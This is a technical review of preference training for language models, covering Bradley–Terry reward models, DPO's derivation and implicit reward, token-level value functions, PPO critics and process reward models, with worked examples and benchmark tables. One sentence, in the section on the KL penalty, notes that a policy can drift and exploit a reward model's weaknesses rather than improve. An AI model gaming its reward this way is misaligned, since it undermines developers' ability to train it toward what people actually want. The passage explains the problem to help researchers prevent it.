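# Reward models and direct preference optimisation: explicit and implicit value functions for language models

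## How reward models and direct preference optimisation learn from preferences

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between answers. People, or other models used in their place, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. Preference training follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, and usually also supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate answers that people wrote. Developers use two main methods. In two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (two-stage RLHF), they first train a separate network, the reward model, to score the quality of each answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO still gives every answer an implicit score, which anyone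 with the model from before and after training can compute from how much the answer's probability rose or fell.

Comparisons are attractive because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, and add that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer for a model to imitate.

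Learning a reward from comparisons predates its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. A network fitted to the choices then supplied the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. They preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

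*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model could be trained towards the same mathematical objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The first results were good but came from small models, with up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with two-stage RLHF.

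### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

This distribution over answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain how the field's other terms apply to language models. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. Text generation has no built-in reward like the win or loss at the end of a game of Go, so someone has to construct one from data.

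Reward models and direct preference optimisation learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator marked GPT-4's answer as better. The pair doesn't include a grade or a reason, so we can't tell from it whether the annotator cared about the correct name, the caution or the full sentences.

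Both methods also need a reference model, written π_ref. This is the language model before preference training, normally produced by supervised fine-tuning, and its weights stay fixed while the policy changes.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from marks to numbers, both methods rely on a model of choice that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of a judge picking y₁ over y₂ depends only on the two scores:

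P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

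A reward model's predicted choice between two answers to a prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to that prompt leaves each predicted choice the same, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and no number of compared pairs can determine where zero lies. DPO depends on this property.

The model also assumes that people's error rate falls towards zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues instead built in a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the choice. Annotators also judge quality differently from one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 73% of the time. The standard forms of two-stage RLHF and DPO both start from Bradley and Terry's formula, but noisy labels may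 not harm them equally. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write that a separate reward model can smooth out noise in the training data, whereas DPO is highly sensitive to it because the policy overfits to the pairs it is trained on.

### The explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is a language model with its last layer swapped out. As a language model reads a text, it computes at each position a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which summarises the text up to that point. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters the list has 4,096 entries. Normally a large matrix then converts the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, developers remove this matrix and put in its place a single vector u, as long as the hidden state. The reward is the product of u with the hidden state h at the end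 of the answer:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Practitioners call u a linear head. Training adjusts it, and usually the whole network beneath it, so that the observed choices become as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. For one pair, that means making this loss small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Liu and colleagues note that if the underlying network stayed fixed, training would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two hidden states.

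Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, so they processed all pairs from one prompt as a unit. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for the policy of 175 billion, because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. An explicit reward model therefore need not be the same size as its policy. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives one pass through the data as the usual practice, again to avoid overfitting.

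Researchers commonly evaluate a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72% on contractors whose choices were in the training data and 70% on other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, which suggests that much of the remaining error came from disagreement between people rather than from a fault in the network.

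A reward model is useful even without further training of the language model. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N answers from the language model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-N sampling as a baseline and found that in dialogue the benefit levelled off at about 128 answers. They called the method impractical because the language model must generate N answers to every question.

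### Training the policy against the reward

The second stage of two-stage RLHF builds the gain into the weights. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and reference are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strong the penalty is, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

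The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on only a certain range of answers, and its scores outside that range are unreliable. Liu and colleagues write that without the penalty, the policy can drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

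The objective is difficult to optimise directly because an answer is a string of discrete tokens that the policy samples at random, and ordinary gradient descent cannot pass back through the sampling step, so developers use reinforcement learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017), raises the probability of sampled answers that receive a higher reward than expected. It also clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move the policy too far in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops the network PPO uses to predict the expected reward, which is typically as large as the policy, and instead calculates the baseline from the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt.

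The network that GRPO drops is a value function, which estimates, partway through an answer, what reward the finished answer will get. It adds to the memory needed for training. Xiao and colleagues count four models in memory at once for classic RLHF (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and two for DPO.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

DPO begins with the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix one prompt x. Because the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, it can go inside the same average as the reward:

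E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, and the task becomes to minimise

E[log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

The next move is to fold the reward into the denominator of the fraction. Since r/β equals log exp(r/β), the denominator becomes π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This is positive for every answer the reference model can produce, but over all answers it does not in general add up to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by the total repairs that. Call the total Z(x), and call the repaired distribution π_r:

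Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all possible answers y

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

With these definitions, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the reward, the policy affects only the KL divergence. This reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_r, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

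As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer that anyone could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues' contribution was to read the equation in the other direction. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Any reward function is thus expressible through the policy that is optimal for it. The troublesome Z is still there, but it depends on the prompt and not on the answer. The two answers in a preference pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model looks only at the difference between their rewards. Subtract one reward from the other and β log Z(x) cancels:

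P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π_r(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

No reward model appears in this expression any more, only two language models. What remains is to replace the unknown optimal policy π_r with the policy π in training and to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The DPO loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

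The quantity β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward. Replacing u · h with it in the explicit reward model's loss gives the DPO loss. DPO fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the network being trained. Lambert remarks that people often misunderstand this point and think DPO trains a policy without a reward model.

Each gradient step on the loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The step scales both pushes by β and by a weight between 0 and 1, which is σ(implicit reward of y⁻ minus implicit reward of y⁺). Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get the strongest push, and pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. They set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation.

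In plain DPO, the policy generates no answers during training and learns from a fixed set of pairs, whose answers may come from an earlier version of the model or from other models. PPO and GRPO instead score answers that the policy has just produced. The online variant of DPO also uses new answers, sampling pairs from the current model and having a reward model or another judge label them.

### A worked example

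Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected answer 0.2. After some training the tuned model gives them 0.5 and 0.1, while every other answer keeps the probability it had. Let β be 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Tuned probability | log(π/π_ref) | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.022 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | −0.069 |
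| All others together | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the two rewards is about 0.092, and σ(0.092) is about 0.52, so under the implicit reward model the probability that a judge would pick the chosen answer is about 52%. At the start of training this probability was exactly 50%, because the policy and reference were identical and every implicit reward was zero. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.648.

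The result is small partly because the implicit reward counts only the change from the reference model. The reference model already favoured the chosen answer by two to one, and the trained model favours it by five to one, so the odds have grown by a factor of 2.5. The small β then shrinks the effect further. With β at 1, the same probabilities would imply a preference of 71%. To reach 73% with β at 0.1, training would have to shift the odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Such a large shift is more plausible when spread over a real answer's many tokens. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens long and supplies the whole shift, each token needs to become only about 5% more probable.

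Multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) recovers the tuned model's probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. These add up to 1, so Z is 1 and log Z is 0. An explicit reward model that gave the same answers 1.022, 0.931 and 1.000, each higher by 1, would predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy, but Z would be e¹⁰ and β log Z would be 1. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, each full set of reward functions that differ from one another only by a constant for each prompt contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Writing the reward this way therefore excludes no pattern of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model could express, although whether DPO and two-stage RLHF end at the same policy depends on further conditions.

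DPO's loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. In a variant of the example, tuning lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 0.4 to 0.2 and that of the rejected answer from 0.2 to 0.05. The rejected answer's probability fell by a larger factor, so the implied preference is still about 52%, and the loss, at 0.659, is still lower than at the start. The missing 0.35 of probability has gone to answers that no annotator compared. Lambert reports that such a joint decline is common in practice. The extent of the harm is not well known, but Lambert considers the decline a possible reason why methods that learn from the policy's own fresh answers can do better than plain DPO.

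### One loss, two ways to compute the score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, stress that an explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model, train on the same preference pairs and minimise the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies the linear head to the hidden state at the end of the answer. The implicit model keeps the original output layer and adds up how much more or less probable each token has become than it was under the reference model.

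This difference leads to others. An implicit reward model can also generate text, and raising its score for an answer makes it more likely to produce that answer. An explicit reward model lacks the layer needed to generate text. The implicit score requires probabilities from two models, though Lambert notes that developers can compute and store the reference model's probabilities before training, which halves peak memory. Because the implicit score is a sum over tokens, its running total can score an unfinished answer, whereas an explicit reward model learns to score complete answers and needs extra training to score partial ones.

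Comparing an explicit reward model with an implicit one isolates the effect of the score much better than comparing two-stage RLHF with DPO, because everything else can be held fixed. Switching from PPO to DPO changes the score, the source of the answers, the optimiser and often the size of the scoring network. If PPO produces the better policy, the explicit reward model may be responsible, or the freshly sampled answers may be, and it is hard to tell which from that comparison alone.

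### Steering, and where the evidence comes from

Steering a frozen model means changing its output at inference time without changing its weights. A value function, explicit or implicit, scores the possible continuations of an unfinished answer, and the system favours those that score well. The idea predates DPO, and Ouyang and colleagues cite work that used a second, usually smaller language model to guide the first.

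Evidence about how explicit and implicit scores differ comes from four kinds of work. Mathematical proofs establish when the two routes must lead to the same policy and when they can diverge, usually for idealised models or unlimited data. Ranking experiments give both kinds of reward model the same pairs of answers and count how often each ranks the chosen answer first. This isolates the scoring method, but a model that ranks answers well does not necessarily train a good policy. Experiments on finished systems, whether trained on one objective, trained on several at once or steered while frozen, measure what users would see, but they seldom vary one thing at a time. Developers' own reports show which methods they chose for models that people use. These reports are the least controlled evidence, and Lambert observes that much of the research behind them stays inside large technology companies.

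## How value functions for unfinished answers are trained

Any method that adjusts a language model's output token by token needs to estimate how good an answer will be before most of it is written. Ordinary explicit reward models do this poorly. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven of them, built on language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Given both complete answers in a pair, the models ranked the better one higher 84% to 94% of the time. Given only the first half of each answer, they did so 48% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The training loss uses only the output at the last token, so the models aren't trained to produce meaningful outputs at earlier tokens.

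Another way is to let the language model finish the answer several times from each point and score the results. This is sound but takes a lot of computation. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that a common way of labelling maths solutions, with ten steps and eight sampled continuations per step, requires 80 generated solutions per problem. A value function replaces the sampling with a pass through a network.

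### Text generation as a decision process

Each state is a prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), and each action is the next token. The reward is zero until the answer ends, when a reward model or an automatic checker scores it. The value V(s) is the expected reward from prefix s, and the Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected reward after adding token a to s. For text, the two are almost the same, because Q(s, a) is the value of the longer prefix.

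The expected reward for an unfinished answer depends on which policy finishes it. Suppose answers are two tokens long, each token is a or b, and the reference model picks either with probability ½. The rewards are 2 for aa, 0 for ab, and 1 for both ba and bb. If the reference model finishes the answer, starting with a leads to a reward of 2 or 0, which averages 1, and starting with b always leads to 1, so the first token makes no difference to the expected reward. But a policy that has learned to follow a with another a would do better to start with a.

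### The value function inside a DPO model

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as a single choice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) redoes the derivation token by token and finds that the tuned model contains a value function.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token. The soft value V*(s) of a prefix s is the highest expected value, over all policies, of the final reward minus the sum of β log(π/π_ref) over the tokens still to come. A finished answer has no tokens left to generate, so its soft value is its reward r(x, y).

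One token before the end, the best policy chooses a distribution over next tokens that maximises

Σ π(a | s) · [V*(s, a) − β log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s))], summed over all tokens a

where (s, a) is the prefix with a appended. DPO's derivation solved this problem for whole answers. Here V*(s, a) stands where the reward stood, and the solution has the same form:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp(V*(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

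V*(s) = β log Z(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V*(s, a)/β)

With these values in hand, the same step gives the values one token earlier, and so on back to the prompt. The two lines are a form of the soft Bellman equations, which *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) also gives with the reference model written out. Taking the logarithm of the upper line and substituting V*(s) for β log Z(s) gives

β log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = V*(s, a) − V*(s)

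So each token's log-ratio, times β, is the amount by which that token changed the soft value. Adding up the first t tokens makes all the intermediate values cancel:

log(π*(y₁…y_t | x)/π_ref(y₁…y_t | x)) = [V*(x, y₁…y_t) − V*(x)] / β

The summed log-ratio of a prefix equals the change in soft value V* since the prompt, divided by β. For a complete answer, V* equals the reward, so the formula becomes the one for DPO's implicit reward.

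With β at 1, the two-token example gives these numbers:

| Prefix | Average value under the reference | Soft value | Optimal policy's probability | Summed log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 1 | 1.24 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1.43 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.24 |
| aa | 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −1.24 |
| ba | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| bb | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.24 |

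After a first a, the optimal policy picks a again 88% of the time. The average reward is then 1.76, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.33 leaves a soft value of 1.43. The soft value of b is only 1, so the optimal policy picks a as the first token 61% of the time, compared with 50% if it used the average values. The last column equals the soft value minus 1.24 in every row. A negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a token is bad, since b scores −0.24 but always leads to a reward of 1.

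The result is exact for the optimal policy, which a trained model only approximates. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also prove that every language model is optimal for some reward, so having a value function inside the model does not guarantee that the function is good. Their evidence that DPO finds a useful one is suggestive. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and inserted two mistakes, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. A DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters gave the wrong words low scores and scored the other words about the same as before, although it was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries. They describe the observation as qualitative and call for larger studies.

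### Training a network to score prefixes

An explicit value function, or prefix scorer, needs no such detour. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (2021) supplies the usual recipe. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, write its loss for one answer of T tokens as

loss = ½ Σ (V_θ(x, y₁…y_t) − r(x, y))², summed over t from 1 to T

Every prefix of the answer gets the final reward as its target. The same prefix, or a similar one, appears in both good and bad answers, and the prediction that minimises the average squared error over their rewards is the mean reward. This averaging compensates for the crudeness of individual targets, which can differ even though the opening words of a good answer may be no better than those of a bad one. In the example, half of the answers that begin with a have a final reward of 2 and half have a final reward of 0, so the loss pushes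 V_θ(a) to 1.

The mean is taken over whatever model wrote the training answers. Mudgal and colleagues show that the FUDGE loss leads to the reference model's average reward if the reference model wrote them. Their own variant, CD-Q, removes that condition. Its target for an unfinished prefix is the network's current estimate for each possible next token, averaged with the reference model's probabilities:

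target = Σ π_ref(z | s) · V_θ(s, z), summed over all tokens z

At the end of the answer, the target is the actual reward. Training holds the target fixed while it adjusts the estimate, so information about the reward passes back from the last token to the first. The answers can then come from any source, but the reference model must be available to provide the probabilities.

In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) train an implicit value function with DPO and an explicit one with FUDGE on the same preference data, and use the symbol V* for both. But because the FUDGE scorer is trained on the answers in the dataset, it learns an average over those answers, which is neither the soft value nor, in general, the reference model's average.

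Researchers have also applied the squared-error method to reasoning, where the reward is whether the final answer is correct. *FreePRM* (2025) describes an earlier method, OVM, that learns values for partial maths solutions in this way. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million reasoning traces and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model that scores every token, without having to define what counts as a step.

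Nikulkov folds the same idea into the reward model itself. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), keeps the Bradley–Terry loss on the last token and adds two small terms. One pulls each intermediate output towards the model's own final score, as FUDGE does, and the other pulls it towards the output at the next token, much like CD-Q. The labels and the architecture stay the same. The table gives accuracy on complete answers and on first halves for four sizes of the Qwen3 model, with an implicit scorer trained by a DPO-type loss on the same pairs:

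| Base model | Ordinary reward model: full / half | Implicit scorer: full / half | TCRM: full / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 83.9% / 48.0% | 78.2% / 73.6% | 84.2% / 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 90.3% / 52.0% | 83.0% / 77.8% | 90.4% / 74.3% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% / 60.1% | 83.4% / 79.7% | 93.6% / 88.7% |
| 32 billion | 93.5% / 60.1% | 82.6% / 78.3% | 93.6% / 88.9% |

Half an answer evidently contains most of what a scorer needs, so the near-random results of ordinary reward models come from their training. The implicit scorer judges half-answers well without special training, as the theory predicts, and at 8 billion parameters and below it generally matches or beats TCRM. Above that size it stops improving, while TCRM gains another 14 points. Tuning may account for part of the gap, because Nikulkov trained the implicit scorer with different software and a much lower learning rate after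 DPO training proved unstable in the original set-up.

### PPO's critic

PPO's value function, called the critic, is also explicit. The reward model stays fixed and scores finished answers, while the critic predicts at every token how much more reward the current policy will receive, including KL penalties if they are part of the reward. If this prediction rises after a token, PPO raises that token's probability.

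The critic's target therefore changes during training. In the two-token example, the right value for prefix a is 1 at the start, when the policy still equals the reference model, and 1.43 if training reaches the optimum. Over a successful run, the critic's estimate has to change from the average value to the soft value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, describe this changing target as a basic difference between PPO and methods that learn the optimal value directly, whose target stays fixed.

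Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which works poorly if the reward model's outputs on unfinished text are noise. Nikulkov found that such a critic needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, and that the policy learned from bad signals in the meantime. A TCRM model could serve as both reward model and critic without further training. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar final reward scores. In a variant where the critic had a small trainable add-on, a language model acting as judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons and the standard one in 34.3%. The rest were ties or depended on the order of the answers. It's a little surprising that a frozen critic still works as the policy changes, and the result comes from one set-up.

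### Average value or soft value

Mudgal and colleagues prove that their scorer leads to the optimal policy for their objective, while Zhou and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so for a different objective. Controlled Decoding values each next token by the reward expected if the reference model writes everything after it, with a KL penalty for that token alone. Mudgal and colleagues describe this as more restrictive than the whole-answer objective behind RLHF and DPO. Zhou and colleagues judge the method by the whole-answer objective, which requires the soft value.

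In the two-token example, guiding with the average values produces aa 44% of the time, compared with 53% for the soft values. Expected reward minus KL penalty is 1.22 with the average values and 1.24 with the soft ones. The difference is small here, but Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which guiding with average values clearly fails to raise the reward or strays too far from the reference model.

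The size of the disagreement depends on β. The soft value can also be written without any reference to the optimal policy:

V*(s) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)], averaged over the reference model's completions of s

This value is close to the plain average when β is large and close to the best completion's reward when β is small. For prefix a, it is 1.05 with β at 10 and 1.93 with β at 0.1. Yuan and colleagues prove that it always lies between the average and the maximum. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses the maximum itself, training a network to predict the best reward reachable from a prefix, which is 2 for a. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, such a scorer never ranks a prefix of the best answer below another prefix, a guarantee that Controlled Decoding lacks.

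The choice between the average value and the soft value matters less in maths with a checkable answer than in chat, where rewards come in degrees. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the reference model answers correctly with probability p from a given prefix, the average value is p and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p·exp(1/β)). Both increase with p, so they rank prefixes in the same order and differ only in the spacing between values.

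An explicit network can also learn the soft value, because the average in the formula is over completions by the reference model, which anyone can sample. Q♯, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the distribution of final rewards from each prefix. For a, the reward is equally likely to be 2 or 0, while for b it is always 1. Both have an average of 1, so the plain average would not distinguish them. The distribution gives the soft value for any β without retraining, whereas a DPO model is tied to the β used in its training.

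Guidance leads the language model to prefixes that the reference model seldom produces, so a scorer trained on the reference model's answers has seen few examples of them. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) identifies this as a main reason why value functions trained only on such answers fall short of the optimal value. Its method generates answers with the guided model, retrains the scorer on them and repeats. In Q♯, the guided model writes the beginning of each training answer and the reference model writes the rest, which changes the prefixes without changing the target.

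### Step scores from outcome labels

Value functions for unfinished answers are used most in mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the final result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a step's score can measure either whether the step is correct in itself or how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. A value function measures the contribution, so it may give a mistaken step a high score if the model usually recovers from it.

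Yuan and colleagues obtain step scores without step labels. They train a language model so that β log(π/π_ref) over the full solution predicts whether the final answer is right, then score each step by how much it changes this log-ratio. They show that the log-ratio of a prefix is the soft value for the model's own implicit reward. This holds for any pair of language models, because averaging π/π_ref over the reference model's completions of a prefix gives the ratio for that prefix. The training loss can therefore be DPO's or one that classifies single solutions as right or wrong.

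They trained scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each, and used them to choose among up to 64 solutions from each of three models. The DPO version reached an average accuracy of 50.4%, and the classification version reached 48.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, reached 47.8%. The classification version used about one thirty-ninth as much computing power as Math-Shepherd for data and training combined. Extra training on step labels brought no further gain, though the labels were noisy. The DPO training also made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse at solving problems itself, reducing its accuracy on the test problems from 45.2% to 25.8%.

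PRIME, published by Cui and colleagues in 2025, used these scores for training rather than for choosing answers. According to the surveys *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) and *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), the implicit scorer gives a reward to every token in each new batch of solutions, and PRIME computes the policy's updates from these rewards. Training the scorer requires only final-answer labels, so it can continue as the policy changes.

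Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, identify a weakness in the whole approach. Training constrains only the total reward for a finished solution, while step scores depend on how that total is divided among the steps. In the two-token example, take a single training pair with *aa* preferred to *ba*, and suppose training has made the implicit reward of *aa* higher by 1. One model might produce *a* as the first token 73% of the time and leave the second token even. Another might leave the first token even and produce *a* as the second token 82% of the time after *a* but 30% after *b*. Both models have the same loss, but the prefix *a* scores 0.38 under the first and 0 under the second. The right probabilities for every possible answer would determine the division, but real data cover only a tiny fraction of those answers.

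Their remedy, the implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM), keeps the log-ratio and changes the loss. It divides the running total at each token by the number of tokens so far and trains each average to predict the final outcome. This in effect applies FUDGE's rule, which uses the final result as the target for every prefix, to an implicit score. The table compares IPVRM with Yuan and colleagues' implicit scorer and with Q-RM, an explicit scorer, on ProcessBench, which tests how well they find the mistaken step in a maths solution. The last three columns give average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

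| Base model | ProcessBench F1: implicit scorer | Q-RM | IPVRM | Accuracy: GRPO, final answer only | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

PRIME helped the Qwen models and slightly hurt the Llama models, compared with rewarding only the final answer. IPVRM did better than PRIME on all four models, but on the Llama models it beat the final-answer reward by half a point or less. Its advantage is also mostly limited to unfinished text. When choosing among complete solutions from Qwen3-8B, IPVRM scored 46.8% and the older implicit scorer 46.7%. Part of the older scorer's deficit on ProcessBench may be due to poor transfer to new formats, because the solutions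 in ProcessBench were formatted differently from the training data.

Nikulkov found a narrower gap on ProcessBench, where TCRM scored 44.9 and the best implicit scorer scored 43.2. Both used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same maths training data. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. Its larger size explains part of the difference, but outcome labels clearly haven't made step labels redundant.

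Other successors score larger units than tokens. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) scores each action of an agent with a DPO-type loss, using the previous version of the policy as the reference model, so it is not limited to right-or-wrong outcomes as PRIME is. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) scores whole turns of a conversation, on the grounds that token-level scores generalise poorly. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token-level scores during DPO training. The overall ranking of tokens drew closer to the final one as training went on, but the top-scoring fifth at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end.

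## What theory proves about when the two methods agree

Two-stage RLHF and DPO start from the same objective, but DPO's derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution over answers. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters and learns from a limited set of preference pairs. Whether the two methods still reach the same policy depends largely on which rewards the reward model can represent and which policies the language model can represent.

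### Matching reward and policy classes

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods are equivalent under a few assumptions. The policy class is the set of policies that the language model can represent, and the reward class is the set of scoring functions that the reward model can represent. The main assumption is that the reward class consists of exactly the functions log π(y | x), where π is a policy in the policy class. Both methods must also find the exact optimum of their losses. The simplest version of the result has no reference model. It sets β to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for the policy's randomness (entropy).

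Under these assumptions, both methods return the same policy. Suppose the scoring function that best fits the pairs is log π̂, for some policy π̂. Direct training on the pairs gives π̂. Two-stage RLHF first fits the score log π̂, then finds the policy that maximises this score plus entropy. That policy is proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂. This holds however many pairs there are and whichever answers they cover, because any flaw in the data affects both methods equally.

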